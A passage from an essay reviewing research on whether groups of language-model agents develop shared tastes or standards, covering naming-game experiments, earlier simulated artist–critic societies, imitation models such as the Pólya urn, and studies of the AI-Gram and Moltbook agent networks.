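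The cause is how the models respond to their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent that matched its partner in the first round nearly always repeated the letter, and one that failed to match nearly always switched. Up to this point, agents chose the two letters about equally often. But an agent that played M against Q, switched to Q, and then met a partner playing M chose M 85% of the time after these two failures. When the letters were swapped, the model chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen it 85% of the time. Averaged over the most likely memories, the chance of choosing M was 51% in the first round, 49% in the second and 56% in the third. Agents therefore met M more often in later rounds, which made them more likely to play it themselves.

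This bias is hard to describe as human taste. Ashery and colleagues found it even with random strings of letters and digits, which nobody is known to have a liking for. They also found it in a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained. That model's first choices between the strings "XtmT2C" and "hsa1P6" were nearly even, but after one round it chose "hsa1P6" 63% of the time. The weights evidently contain dispositions that no critic or rater put there on purpose. A group of agents could therefore develop preferences that are far from human taste but still come from its model.

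Other pairs of names gave different results. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24. Ashery and colleagues count this as a collective bias too, although a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. Chance could also explain the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups chose M over Q in 26 of 40 runs, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

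When Llama 3 agents chose between F and J, the result was close to an ideal arbitrary choice. Each group agreed, but the letter depended on who met whom and which letters the agents happened to draw. When they chose between M and Q, their first choices did not predict the outcome, yet every group settled on M. The preference for M arose only through interaction, but the details of the interaction made no difference. Someone who saw only the unanimous groups might think the model had always preferred M, and someone who saw only the first choices might expect M and Q to win equally often.

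### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group held to its letter. They started with groups of agents whose memories contained only one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest of the group.

| Model | Runs won by M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
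|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Earlier experiments with people put the threshold at about 25%. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents came close, at 21% for either letter. In Llama 2 groups, committed agents had to make up two thirds of the group to replace M. Llama 3.1 agents that began in complete agreement on Q drifted to M without any committed agents. For that model, the way the weights responded to a shared history of playing Q mattered more than the history itself, as the weaker inheritance claim predicts.

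### Whether the agents were repeating what they had read

Barrie and Törnberg think that the agents may have agreed because they recognised the experiment. Language models are trained on text about coordination games, and may have learned from it that the players end up agreeing. To check, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory the game resembled, what a player should do after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most of the models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted general agreement. Barrie and Törnberg also object that, after a match, the simulation has both players keep only the name they matched on, which makes later matches more likely.

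Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. When they asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, the models always said one opponent. The advice to repeat a successful choice makes sense against one opponent, but in a group it could prevent agreement, because different pairs would lock in different letters. The agents did not follow the advice rigidly. A Llama 3.1 agent that had matched on M and then met a partner playing Q switched to Q 84% of the time. They also argued that the advice treats all letters alike, so it cannot explain why M should beat Q.

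The reply is persuasive about which letter wins. Knowing that players in such games agree does not give an agent a reason to pick M, and Llama 3.1 could not have learned to abandon Q from any published account of the naming game. The reply is less persuasive about why agents agree at all, because the prompt rewards them for matching and any model that understood the rules would try to match. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that groups of agents create anything. The collective bias is better evidence, since it is in neither the prompt nor the agents' first choices.

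### How the size of a group changes the outcome

In a later paper from the same research group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran the game with eleven pairs of socially loaded words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes created a preference where the agents had been neutral, and sometimes strengthened or reversed an existing one. Single Llama agents, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay" as the word to coordinate on, but groups of them usually settled on "gay". Given "her" and "his", the four models behaved almost identically as individuals, yet groups of Phi and QwQ agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his".

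Groups of language-model agents can reverse the bias their members start with, which counts against the view that agent societies only amplify what their models inherited. Reversal is possible because the agents' preference depends on what they remember. In the standard mathematical version of the naming game, players have a fixed bias, so a group can only strengthen it.

To simulate groups of thousands, Flint and colleagues replaced the live agents with a table of probabilities. An agent that remembers up to five rounds of a two-word game can be in any of 1,365 memory states. For each state, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose each word, then used these probabilities to run the simulations. The results closely matched those from live agents.

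Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of a hundred in 98% and groups of a thousand in practically all. A few chance matches early on can lead a small group to settle on either word, but in a large group chance averages out and small asymmetries in the model's responses determine the outcome. The group size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

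For an infinitely large group, the team could write the process as an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term removes agents from state k, since each meeting changes what they remember. The double sum adds the agents that arrive there, over all the possible pairs of memories that might meet. Complete agreement on either word is a solution in which nothing changes any more. The team then checked whether the group would return to agreement after a small disturbance.

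For some pairs of words, only one of the two agreements was stable in this sense, and a large group that started with the other would always abandon it. For other pairs, both were stable. A large group starting with empty memories still reached the same word every time, but a group that already agreed on the other word would keep it. History can therefore matter even in a very large society, if something other than ordinary chance sets its starting point. Large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree at all when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

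These results complicate comparisons between independent worlds. If a hundred poet agents settled on bare lists in one world and consoling rhymes in another, each world's history would clearly have shaped its taste. But if every world settled on bare lists, interaction might still have produced that taste, as it produced the preference for M. To tell whether it had, researchers would also need to see what the agents prefer after working alone for just as long.

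They also give the inheritance view its best support. A table of one model's responses, together with the rules for who meets whom, is enough to predict what thousands of agents will do. Flint and colleagues argue that collective bias cannot be reduced to individual tendencies. That is true of the agents' first choices, but less true of the whole table, which describes only how a single agent responds to different memories. Like the glider, the group's preference follows from the parts, although none of the parts has it.

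### Why a shared name is not a standard

The agents' agreement on M is not a standard of quality, because playing M, like driving on the left, is correct only while the others do it. The committed minorities changed which letter was correct without giving any reasons. They kept playing the other letter until the remaining agents did better by switching to it.

Agreement on M also doesn't help the agents judge anything else. If the researchers then offered them a choice between B and K, that agreement would give the agents no reason to call either letter better. A group that had come to prefer, for example, letters made only of straight lines could choose K and criticise an agent that chose B. That preference would be a primitive standard, though still a trivial one.

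The designers also supplied the game's only basis for judging choices. They told the agents in the prompt that a match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. The agents' interactions determined which letter they matched on, but the agents could not change the scoring rule. In a richer version of the game, Flint and colleagues let agents add short reasons for their choices, which went into their partners' memories. Preferences still grew stronger in larger groups. But the score depended only on whether the words matched, so an agent still lost points if it gave a good reason for a word its partner hadn't chosen.

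The agents in the naming game do not know that a group exists, so they lack even part of what Lewis required of a convention. Each behaves as if it had one partner with changeable habits. A poet agent that criticises another's work on behalf of the society would at least have to know that it belonged to one. The naming game still shows, as a theory of endogenous standards requires, that groups of agents can come to share a preference that their members did not have on their own and that nobody chose for them.

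### Artists and critics before language models

Researchers built artificial societies of agents that made and judged things long before language models could do either. These earlier agents are a useful comparison because they were not trained on human text, so they had no human taste to inherit.

In the late 1990s Peter Todd and Gregory Werner simulated a population of "male" composers and "female" critics. Miranda, Kirby and Todd present the model in *On Computational Models of the Evolution of Music* as a way to study how mate choice might shape musical taste. Each critic has a table of how strongly she expects any note to follow any other, and chooses a mate by listening to songs. Their offspring inherit songs and expectations with small changes, so music and taste evolve together. In one version the critics like surprise, and a note scores well if the critic strongly expected a different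 one, which puts the composers under pressure to keep changing their songs.

In *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001), Rob Saunders and John Gero describe agents motivated by curiosity rather than by finding mates. Each agent produces artworks and judges how interesting a work is by how much it differs from what the agent has seen before. It sends especially interesting works to other agents and rewards others for finding such works. When Saunders and Gero varied how much novelty agents looked for, agents with different preferences tended to form separate cliques that rewarded their own members, somewhat like rival schools.

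In both models, interaction determined which songs or pictures the agents admired, and nobody could have listed the favourites in advance. The models went further than the naming game because their agents could also judge new work. A critic could score a song she had never heard, and a curious agent could dismiss a picture that many others had made. But the programmers decided that critics would compare a song's notes with their expectations and that curious agents would measure novelty, so evolution and experience could only set the values within those rules.

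*Simulating Artist and Critic Dynamics* (2014) describes a later model of a gallery in which critics judge differently, by comparing each picture with works by "masters" they favour and with pictures they have already judged. They are closer to Hume's critic, who knows many works and compares them. The paper presents its assumptions about how a gallery works as ones that every reader will disagree with, and offers a framework into which readers can put their own. The critics judge by whichever assumptions the reader chooses and cannot propose others.

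A critic in Todd and Werner's world can come to prefer almost any melody, but it can never come to judge whether a song suits a funeral, because its table cannot represent funerals. Language-model agents have the opposite difficulty. They can consider whether a song suits a funeral without any change to their program, but they learned to do so from people.

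## What imitation can produce

If the hundred poet agents spent the year only reading one another's poems and writing similar ones, they could still end up sharing a taste that none of them had at the start. Imitation doesn't need critics, prizes or arguments, so it is the least demanding way for a society to develop its own tastes. It is harder to say whether those tastes would amount to a standard of quality.

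### Taste as precedent

The most developed case for imitation comes from a theory about people. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, treat a person as if he or she had a language model in the brain. On their account, people act as if they were answering three questions, which come from the work of James March and Johan Olsen:

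1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What kind of person am I?
3. What would someone like me do here?

To simulate a person, the software retrieves relevant memories, the language model answers the first two questions, and its answer to the third becomes the action. The software then stores the episode as a new memory. Leibo and colleagues call this predictive pattern completion, because the model continues a text about a character such as Alice in a plausible way, and Alice does whatever comes next. If Alice is hungry and likes apples, she takes the apple on the table and leaves the banana. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably takes the banana.

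This process does not score outcomes. In the rational-choice models that Leibo and colleagues argue against, people act to satisfy preferences that the modeller has to specify in advance. Here, the process itself produces the preferences. For example, someone with many happy memories of listening to sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music and few of electronic dance music may conclude that she is the kind of person who prefers the folk music. She then chooses it again, which adds another such memory. Her tastes depend on what she happened to hear at home and at school. Leibo and colleagues quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

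This is an idealised picture of people, but it describes language-model agents fairly literally. The theory also explains how agents could come to agree without earning points for matching, as they did in the naming game. For example, a poet agent whose memory is full of bare lists would write another list because that is what poets like it do.

Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A researcher could test whether an agent is sensitive to convention by editing its memory. If the researcher changes "hello" to "duck duck duck" in the agent's memories of greetings, the agent should start greeting people with "duck duck duck", and changing more of these memories should make this more likely. It makes no difference whether the remembered greetings were the agent's own or someone else's.

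Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, express the effect of precedent as an inequality:

p(a | c, m) > p(a | c),

where a is an action, c is the context and m is the agent's memory of what others did. In words, an agent is more likely to do something after seeing others do it. Cross and colleagues tested this mainly on agents buying status goods, but they also had agents choose a colour for a social-media banner. Agents playing people from Los Angeles chose a wide range of colours, and moved towards green when they met other agents and could see their choices. Agents playing people from Kerala, in India, already favoured green heavily, and social contact strengthened the preference.

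Cross and colleagues present the difference between the two populations as an example of path dependence, in which early events determine where a group ends up. But the two populations had different personas (written descriptions of who each agent is), so they differed before any agents interacted. The Kerala result is better described as amplification of that initial difference. Two groups of Los Angeles agents settling on different colours would be stronger evidence of path dependence.

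Leibo and colleagues say that tastes emerge endogenously, but they call anything endogenous if its causes are inside their model of a society. Those causes can include the culture that agents bring from pretraining. Their theory explains how agents that already have a culture might come to differ, and they acknowledge that it explains less about where culture originally came from.

### How little copying needs

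Copying can make groups diverge even when their members have no preferences. The standard illustration is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. For the poets, a red ball could stand for a bare list and a blue ball for a rhymed lyric. Each new poem then takes the form of one picked at random from the archive.

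The chance of drawing red ten times in a row is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11,

because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. For any other number of reds, k, the order of the colours doesn't matter. The denominators still run from 2 to 11, while the numerators run from 1 to k for the reds and from 1 to 10 − k for the blues. Each order therefore has probability k!(10 − k)!/11!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. There are 10!/(k!(10 − k)!) such orders, and multiplying the two gives 1/11 again. Every number of reds from 0 to 10 is equally likely.

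| Reds in ten draws | Possible orders | Chance of each order | Total chance, urn | Total chance, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 1 in 2,772 | 9.1% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 45 | 1 in 495 | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 in 110 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 11 | 9.1% | 0.1% |

Most groups would end up near an even split with a fair coin, but with the urn a group is as likely to produce only lists as to produce five of each.

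The early draws also have a lasting effect. After ten reds the urn holds eleven red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red 92% of the time. On average the share of reds should stay the same, because another red would raise it only slightly, while an unlikely blue would lower it much more. Each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills, and once there are a thousand balls, one more changes it by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so each urn settles at its own mixture.

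Copying alone could produce a society with eleven list poems for every lyric, even if no poet had ever judged a poem. An observer would probably conclude that its poets admired lists. The preference would look stable, it would differ from those of other societies, and tests on fresh copies of the model would not have predicted it. A study of taste therefore needs a neutral condition, in which copying continues but nothing is selected for quality.

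Agents are unlikely to copy as faithfully as the urn does. Suppose each poet copies from the archive with probability q and otherwise writes as a fresh copy of the model would, producing a list with probability b. If lists make up a share x of the archive, the next poem is a list with probability

q × x + (1 − q) × b.

The share of lists tends to fall when x is above b, because this probability is then lower than x, and to rise when x is below b. As long as q is less than 1, every such society eventually returns to b, the taste it inherited.

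The return can be very slow, though. Suppose b is 10%, and 90 of the first 100 poems are lists. If the poets copy half the time, lists should fall to about 13% of the archive by the time it holds 100,000 poems. If they copy nine times in ten, lists should still make up about half of it. A hundred poets each writing three poems a day would take eleven months to fill an archive that size. Researchers running a year-long experiment could therefore easily mistake a slow return for a lasting change of taste.

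Copying can also make majorities grow, much as they did in the naming game. If lists made up 60% of the archive, a poet that looked at five poems and followed the majority would write a list 68% of the time.

All these poets satisfy the inequality, since reading a list makes each of them more likely to write one. But one society keeps whatever mixture it happens to reach, another returns to its inherited taste, and a third approaches unanimity. The outcome depends on how strongly agents respond to precedent, which the inequality does not specify.

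*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect agents to drift back towards the taste they inherited from training. It distinguishes explicit norms, which people recall from memory, from implicit norms, which repetition has worked into the network's weights. Leibo and colleagues expect implicit norms to override explicit ones when the two conflict, and point out that changing a language model's weights alters its behaviour more reliably than prompting does. Because the poets' notes never reach their weights, on this theory anything they learned from one another would be at a disadvantage against what the model learned in training.

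### Copying the reasons

A poet that has only copied lists has no way to judge a short story, and it cannot object to a popular form when popularity is its only guide. Under Leibo and colleagues' definitions, a pattern isn't conventional if people reproduce it because it works better than the alternatives. One of their examples is skilful woodworking, which other people encourage but which also depends on physical criteria such as whether the finished object is stable. A standard of quality for poems would also need a criterion that doesn't depend only on what others copy or encourage.

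People can copy an action without copying a reason for it. Leibo and colleagues describe research on a Jain ritual in India in which worshippers place a flower on an idol. Some worshippers said they did it to become pure like a flower, some said the scent made worship more pleasant, and others said it meant nothing and was simply what Jains do. They could all perform the ritual correctly, but they would have had trouble agreeing on whether a new version was an improvement.

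Good work can survive this kind of copying if something else tests it. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of expert bow makers among the Hadza, who get most of their meat by hunting with these bows. The experts did not know some of the design's trade-offs, and most defended their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". Presumably hunters would still notice a bad bow. Bare lists have no such test unless readers provide one.

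Copying also loses most of a ranking because, as Leibo and colleagues point out, people usually mention only their first choice. Suppose half the poets rank lists first, ballads second and sonnets third, while the other half rank them in the opposite order. Each poet writes only its favourite kind. A newcomer reading the archive would find lists and sonnets but no ballads, and wouldn't learn that every poet ranked ballads second. Leibo and colleagues use a similar example to explain how imitation can lead to polarisation. This loss also means that an imitator may know which poem won without knowing how to compare two that lost.

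A perceptive imitator might work out the criterion from the examples. Language models are good at picking up a pattern from a few cases in a prompt and applying it to a new one. But several rules usually fit the same cases. Poems that are bare lists, for example, are short and leave their meaning unstated, so one poet might learn to value brevity and another reticence. They would discover the difference only when they disagreed about a long poem that left its meaning unstated.

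Copying the criteria themselves would be more direct. A second urn could hold reviews, with each new review taking its main reason from an old one picked at random. Some reviewers complain that a poem explains itself, and others that it does not scan. The arithmetic is the same as before, so chance would decide which complaint became common. But reviewers could apply that complaint to future poems, to popular ones and to their own drafts. A complaint that spread by chance could therefore become a standard, provided that the reviewers judged by it and did not just repeat the words.

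Some evidence suggests that agents pick up one another's words more readily than their opinions. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, ran societies of twelve agents with assigned personas that posted about questions such as whether platforms should label AI-made content. In one condition the agents saw only the topic, and in the other they also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by other agents' likes. After six rounds, the agents that had seen the posts used slightly more similar wording, by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1 for four small models and by 0.011 for three larger ones.

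Opinions changed less consistently. With the smaller models, agents on one side of a question became 3.9 percentage points less likely to stay there, but a single model accounted for most of the effect. The larger models showed no clear change. All the models were small by current standards, with no more than 14 billion parameters, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of reading the posts from the effect of ranking them. Still, if poet agents behaved like this, their reviews might come to sound alike while they kept choosing the same poems as before.

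Agents can copy approval and disapproval as well as reasons. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, a behaviour becomes a norm when a conventional pattern of approval or disapproval supports it. Someone who hears a friend condemn the president's conduct learns what the friend's circle expects of presidents, even if the president never hears about it. Similarly, a poet agent could learn from a harsh review of another poet's work. Approval and disapproval add a pressure to conform that simple copying lacks, but a group could still spread disapproval of rhyme without anyone being able to say what was wrong with rhyming.

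### A network where styles did not spread

*AI-Gram* (Shin, 2026) provides the main evidence that copying is harder than it has looked so far. It describes a social network where 1,007 agents post pictures, comment, follow one another and reply to images with new images. People can like posts but cannot otherwise take part. At the time of the study, the agents had produced 6,255 posts and 4,684 picture replies, including one chain of 60 images.

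Each agent runs on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and has a persona of 100 to 300 words that describes its artistic identity and subjects. Each time it runs, the agent looks at its recent posts and its feed, then decides what to do. The feed contains posts from accounts the agent follows and up to ten random posts, with no ranking by popularity. To make a picture, the agent writes a text prompt for Flux, a separate image generator.

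Shin measured whether agents' styles moved towards those of the agents they interacted with. An image-recognition model called CLIP turned each picture into a list of numbers, and the average of an agent's pictures over three days served as its style. The visual contagion index is

cos(agent's next style, neighbours' average style) − cos(agent's next style, random agents' average style),

where cos is a measure of similarity that equals 1 when two styles point in exactly the same direction. Neighbours count for more if they have interacted more with the agent. A positive index suggests that the agent has moved towards its neighbours.

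The average index over 457 observations was 0.0011 (95% confidence interval −0.0028 to 0.0048), so on average agents were no closer to their neighbours' earlier styles than to those of random agents. A second measure, based on texture, also showed no clear effect.

However, the index measures how close an agent is to its neighbours, not how far it has moved. Connected agents already made pictures about 20% more similar than unconnected agents did, which should have pushed the index above zero even without copying. Shin therefore considers the near-zero result conservative, but the result could also mean the index is insensitive. The average style of many neighbours may look much like that of any other group, so an agent that imitated one admired painter might hardly affect the result.

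Subjects passed between agents more easily than styles did. One chain began with a lion in the style of a medieval manuscript, and later agents drew lions in graphic novel, art deco and mandala styles. An agent devoted to food photography replied with food. Across 498 chains, the average similarity was 0.702 between neighbouring pictures and 0.626 between random pairs. Part of this difference comes from the platform's design, since a picture reply is meant to respond to the theme of the previous picture.

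The evidence that themes spread across the whole network is weaker. Shin grouped the pictures into 90 themes and reported an average reproduction number of 4.13, borrowing a term for how many people one infected person infects. But the formula triples the number of agents who took up a theme within 48 hours, so an average of 4.13 means about 1.4 agents per theme. One agent was enough for a theme to count as spreading, and half the themes met that threshold. Shin acknowledges that agents who post often may hit on the same theme by coincidence.

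### Why the styles held

Shin attributes the stable styles to three features of how the agents were built: the persona outweighs weak social signals, memory is too short for influence to accumulate, and the image generator is only loosely connected to what the agent has seen. Nobody has yet tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

The persona is the most convincing of the three explanations. It appears at the top of everything the agent reads and fixes the answer to the question "What kind of person am I?" An agent with the persona of a watercolour painter still paints in watercolour after seeing a hundred pixel-art lions, because that is what a watercolour painter does. On this reading, the theory of appropriateness would predict the AI-Gram results. But if the theory attributes copying to precedent and the absence of copying to identity, it could explain any result.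 To test it, researchers would have to say in advance how strong a persona must be to outweigh a given amount of precedent.

Memory probably matters too, though perhaps in a different way from the one Shin emphasises. Each time an agent runs, it sees its own recent posts. Leibo and colleagues' definition of precedent includes an agent's own past actions as well as those of other agents, so every AI-Gram agent has a supply of examples in its own style. The agents see little of one another's work. An agent receives a picture only after choosing to reply to it, and gets the rest of the feed as captions and other text, from which it would be hard to pick up another agent's visual style.

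The image generator is the least convincing explanation. Shin argues that social context affects what an agent depicts but not the generator's style settings. But agents with different personas get distinct styles from the generator through their text prompts. An agent that can ask for ukiyo-e because its persona mentions Japanese prints could also ask for it after seeing a print it liked.

Agents that only write are similarly stable. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and finds that the content of agents' posts drifted only modestly. Each agent drifted in its own direction, and the population did not converge. These agents used no image generator, so a loose connection between agent and image generator cannot be the general explanation for the stability. The result also supports the view that current agents barely influence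 one another, at least when nothing rewards them for agreeing. In the naming game, which rewarded agreement, agents influenced one another strongly.

Hostile comments did not lead the AI-Gram agents to change their styles either. Shin counted comments containing any of 20 words, such as "boring", "derivative" and "formulaic", and found that agents who received more of them changed their style slightly less afterwards. The correlation was −0.084, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Shin calls this visual identity reactance, after the human tendency to resist pressure, and suggests that criticism reinforces the agent's persona.

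Shin notes that differences in activity could also explain the result. Agents that post more are likely to attract more comments of every kind, and an average over many pictures changes less from one period to the next than an average over three or four. Shin proposes an experiment in which 20 agents receive hostile comments for a week while 20 similar agents do not. Varying what the comments say would also help. One agent on the network told another, "Every element you add weakens the image. You've added twelve." That gives the artist a reason to revise the picture, whereas being called boring does not.

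## What criticism can produce

A good reason given in criticism of one picture also applies to others. If an agent accepts that extra elements weaken an image, it can look for them in its next picture and in other agents' pictures. Criticism therefore looks like a better source of shared standards than imitation, provided that agents absorb it.

### A society of critics

Kyle Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, worked out how this might happen long before language models could review a poem. He wanted to know when a program that makes things stops being an extension of its programmer's taste. His answer is that it needs "creative autonomy", which has three conditions:

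1. The program can judge a work without consulting anyone while it does so.
2. It starts and guides changes to its own standards, and nobody tells it when or how to make them.
3. Neither its judgements nor the changes are purely random.

A pupil who has mastered a teacher's standard meets the first condition but not the second. The third condition rules out the urn of reviews, in which chance alone decides which complaint becomes common. A society could acquire a standard by chance, but Jennings would not call its members autonomous.

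A programmer might try to secure autonomy by sealing the program off from outside influence. Jennings argues for the opposite, because people develop their own styles by dealing with other creators and critics. He represents what agent i knows about standards as

E_i = ⟨E_i·, E_i1, …, E_ii, …, E_iN⟩,

where E_ij is its knowledge of critic j's standards, E_i· is its knowledge of what a typical critic likes, and E_ii holds any standards of its own. Jennings takes the hardest case, in which E_ii starts out empty. The agent then learns as follows:

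1. It shows a work to a critic, who responds with a verdict, a corrected version or reasons.
2. It adjusts its model of the critic until it can reproduce the response. Whatever holds for most critics goes under the typical critic, and only the exceptions go under individuals.
3. It judges new works by combining the verdicts it expects from the critics, with more weight on the critics it likes. It may like a critic for being similar, popular or familiar, or for having praised its work.

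An agent like this can judge work on its own, but its taste is only a blend of the critics' tastes. Jennings therefore adds pride, which means that the agent remembers its greatest successes and cannot tolerate a large fall in their average score.

Suppose a poet is proudest of a poem that critic A would score at 0.9 and critic B at 0.4. Jennings doesn't specify a formula for combining verdicts, but a weighted average is the simplest. If A has 80% of the weight, the poet scores its own poem at 0.80. If the poet then loses respect for A and cuts A's weight to 30%, the score drops to 0.55. The poet has to keep accurate models of both critics, so it can't pretend that they like the poem more than they do. It can protect its pride only by adding a standard of its own to E_ii, for example that a poem should end on an object. It will then apply this standard to other poems, and both critics may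 disagree with the results.

Jennings describes two other routes. An agent that has to explain why it likes a poem will look for a plausible feature to mention rather than just say that a critic likes it. The explanation may be wrong, but if the agent stores it as a rule, it will affect later judgements. Once the agent has some standards of its own, it may also try to stay fairly close to several critics it admires and experiment until it finds a position that suits it.

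All of this requires more than one critic. A single critic could keep provoking changes until it liked the outcome, and Jennings thinks the agent's taste would then be a "fun-house mirror reflection" of the critic's. With many critics, no single critic can easily steer the agent. Jennings expects agents' distorted ideas of one another's tastes to draw them into clusters of similar styles, and these clusters to shift unpredictably. He presents this as a sketch that still needs an experiment.

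Unlike Jennings's agents, language-model agents start with many inherited standards, and a hundred copies of one model may amount to little more than a single critic. But they are well suited to developing standards by explaining their judgments. A poet agent that keeps its reviews in its notes will read its old explanations before it writes the next review, so an excuse it improvised once could become a rule.

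### What a reason carries

The agent learns a different amount from each of the three kinds of response. Suppose a poet knows that a reviewer has one of 1,024 possible objections to poems, but not which. A vote for or against a poem can rule out half of them at best, so the poet needs at least ten votes to narrow them down to one. It will usually need many more, because a poem can give the reviewer several things to dislike. If a poem is long, rhymed, about autumn and explains itself, a vote against it doesn't show which of these the reviewer objected to.

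A vote gives the poet a score for one poem. If a reviewer deletes the last line instead, the poet can infer that the objection probably concerns that line, but still has to work out what the objection is. If the reviewer writes that the last line explains the poem, the poet knows the objection and can use it as a criterion for later work, including a short story.

The criterion a reviewer states may not be the one behind its judgment. Jennings cites research in which people explained why they preferred one of several identical products. A false reason, like a complaint that spread by chance, could still become a standard, but only if other agents adopt it from what Hart called the internal point of view.

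### Votes and replies on Moltbook

Moltbook, which is modelled on the discussion site Reddit, opened in January 2026. Agents post in topical communities, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. They typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that wakes each agent at intervals and has it follow a checklist from Moltbook's server.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* reports a direct test of whether votes steered what agents wrote. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by one agent and picked out the three with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the three with the lowest. As Shin did with pictures, they turned each post's meaning into a list of numbers and averaged the lists for each group. They then looked at the agent's next ten posts and calculated its Net Progress:

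NP = [d(next, worst) − d(current, worst)] − [d(next, best) − d(current, best)],

where d is a distance that equals 0 when two averages point in the same direction. If an agent's distance from its best-received posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and its distance from its worst-received posts rises from 0.30 to 0.34, its Net Progress is 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. A positive value means that the agent has moved towards what the community liked.

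Net Progress centred on zero. The results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores among the ten posts. Comparing the posts' phrases instead of their meanings made no difference. After agents commented on a post, their next 20 posts were no closer to it than their previous 20 had been.

This is good evidence that votes did not steer these agents, but weaker evidence about whether votes could. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, analysed 1.3 million Moltbook posts and found that 53.9% had no upvotes. When most of an agent's ten posts have the same score, the choice of best and worst is nearly arbitrary, and even an attentive agent would have a Net Progress near zero. The agents may also have been inattentive. The checklist did not tell them to look for replies to their own posts until about 1 March, after the Net Progress data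 end on 8 February, and 91.4% of authors never commented in a thread they had started.

The measure also mostly tracks the topics of posts. If an agent kept writing poems about kitchens but stopped explaining them because readers disliked the explanations, the measure might barely register the change.

People do not always change what they write after a reward. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers gave Reddit users awards and compared their contributions before and after. Over the next 12 hours, the awards generally had no detectable effect on how positive, analytic, emotional or moral the recipients' language was. The one exception was an award from a declared bot that said it had chosen the winner by lottery. This award made later contributions less positive. The lack of response to votes on Moltbook may therefore not be peculiar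 to agents, although 12 hours is a short time for people's taste to change.

### Norms, complaints and rewards

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a month of activity by 148,000 Moltbook agents and describe them as much more sociable. They conclude that the agents converge on community norms, enforce them and respond strongly to social rewards.

The team looked for norms in the 189 communities with at least 100 posts. They grouped each community's posts by similarity, and a language model judged whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a norm. It found at least one clear norm in 130 communities. But the prompt defined a norm as a fixed format, such as giving the item, price and condition in every marketplace post. Such a format may be a convention, or only a template that many agents received from the same place, and it doesn't determine which of the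 posts that follow it are better.

The complaints come closer to a standard of quality. In February, agents flooded Moltbook with posts in a computer-readable format that created units of a token called mbc-20. These made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the flood in ordinary language, and 305 of them were complaints. One read, "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam — zero actual conversations". Sixty communities discussed the token posts without having received any, and half of them had at least one complaint.

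These agents were condemning something very common, and some gave a reason that could apply to other kinds of post. Their criticism therefore partly meets two of the four tests of a standard. But nearly everyone who writes online dislikes spam, so the agents could have learned this objection in training. The platform's instructions also encouraged agents to correct wrong posts, and from 14 February they banned cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community. If an agent disapproves because it is following such an instruction, the disapproval does not originate with the agent. The same is true of agents that researchers prompt to play influencers who disparage luxury goods. Finally, a complaint works as correction only if the offender can take it as a reason to change, which a script that mints tokens cannot do.

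Feng and colleagues' evidence on rewards comes from comparing each agent with its own past. They found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came afterwards. They read a share above 50% as a sign that the reward had made the agent post more. The share averaged about 60% among agents with the most karma (Moltbook's running total of approval) and about 35% among agents with little karma.

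Chance alone explains much of the difference between agents. If an agent writes n posts and any of them is equally likely to be its most popular, an average of (n − 1)/2 posts will follow the popular one. The expected share is therefore

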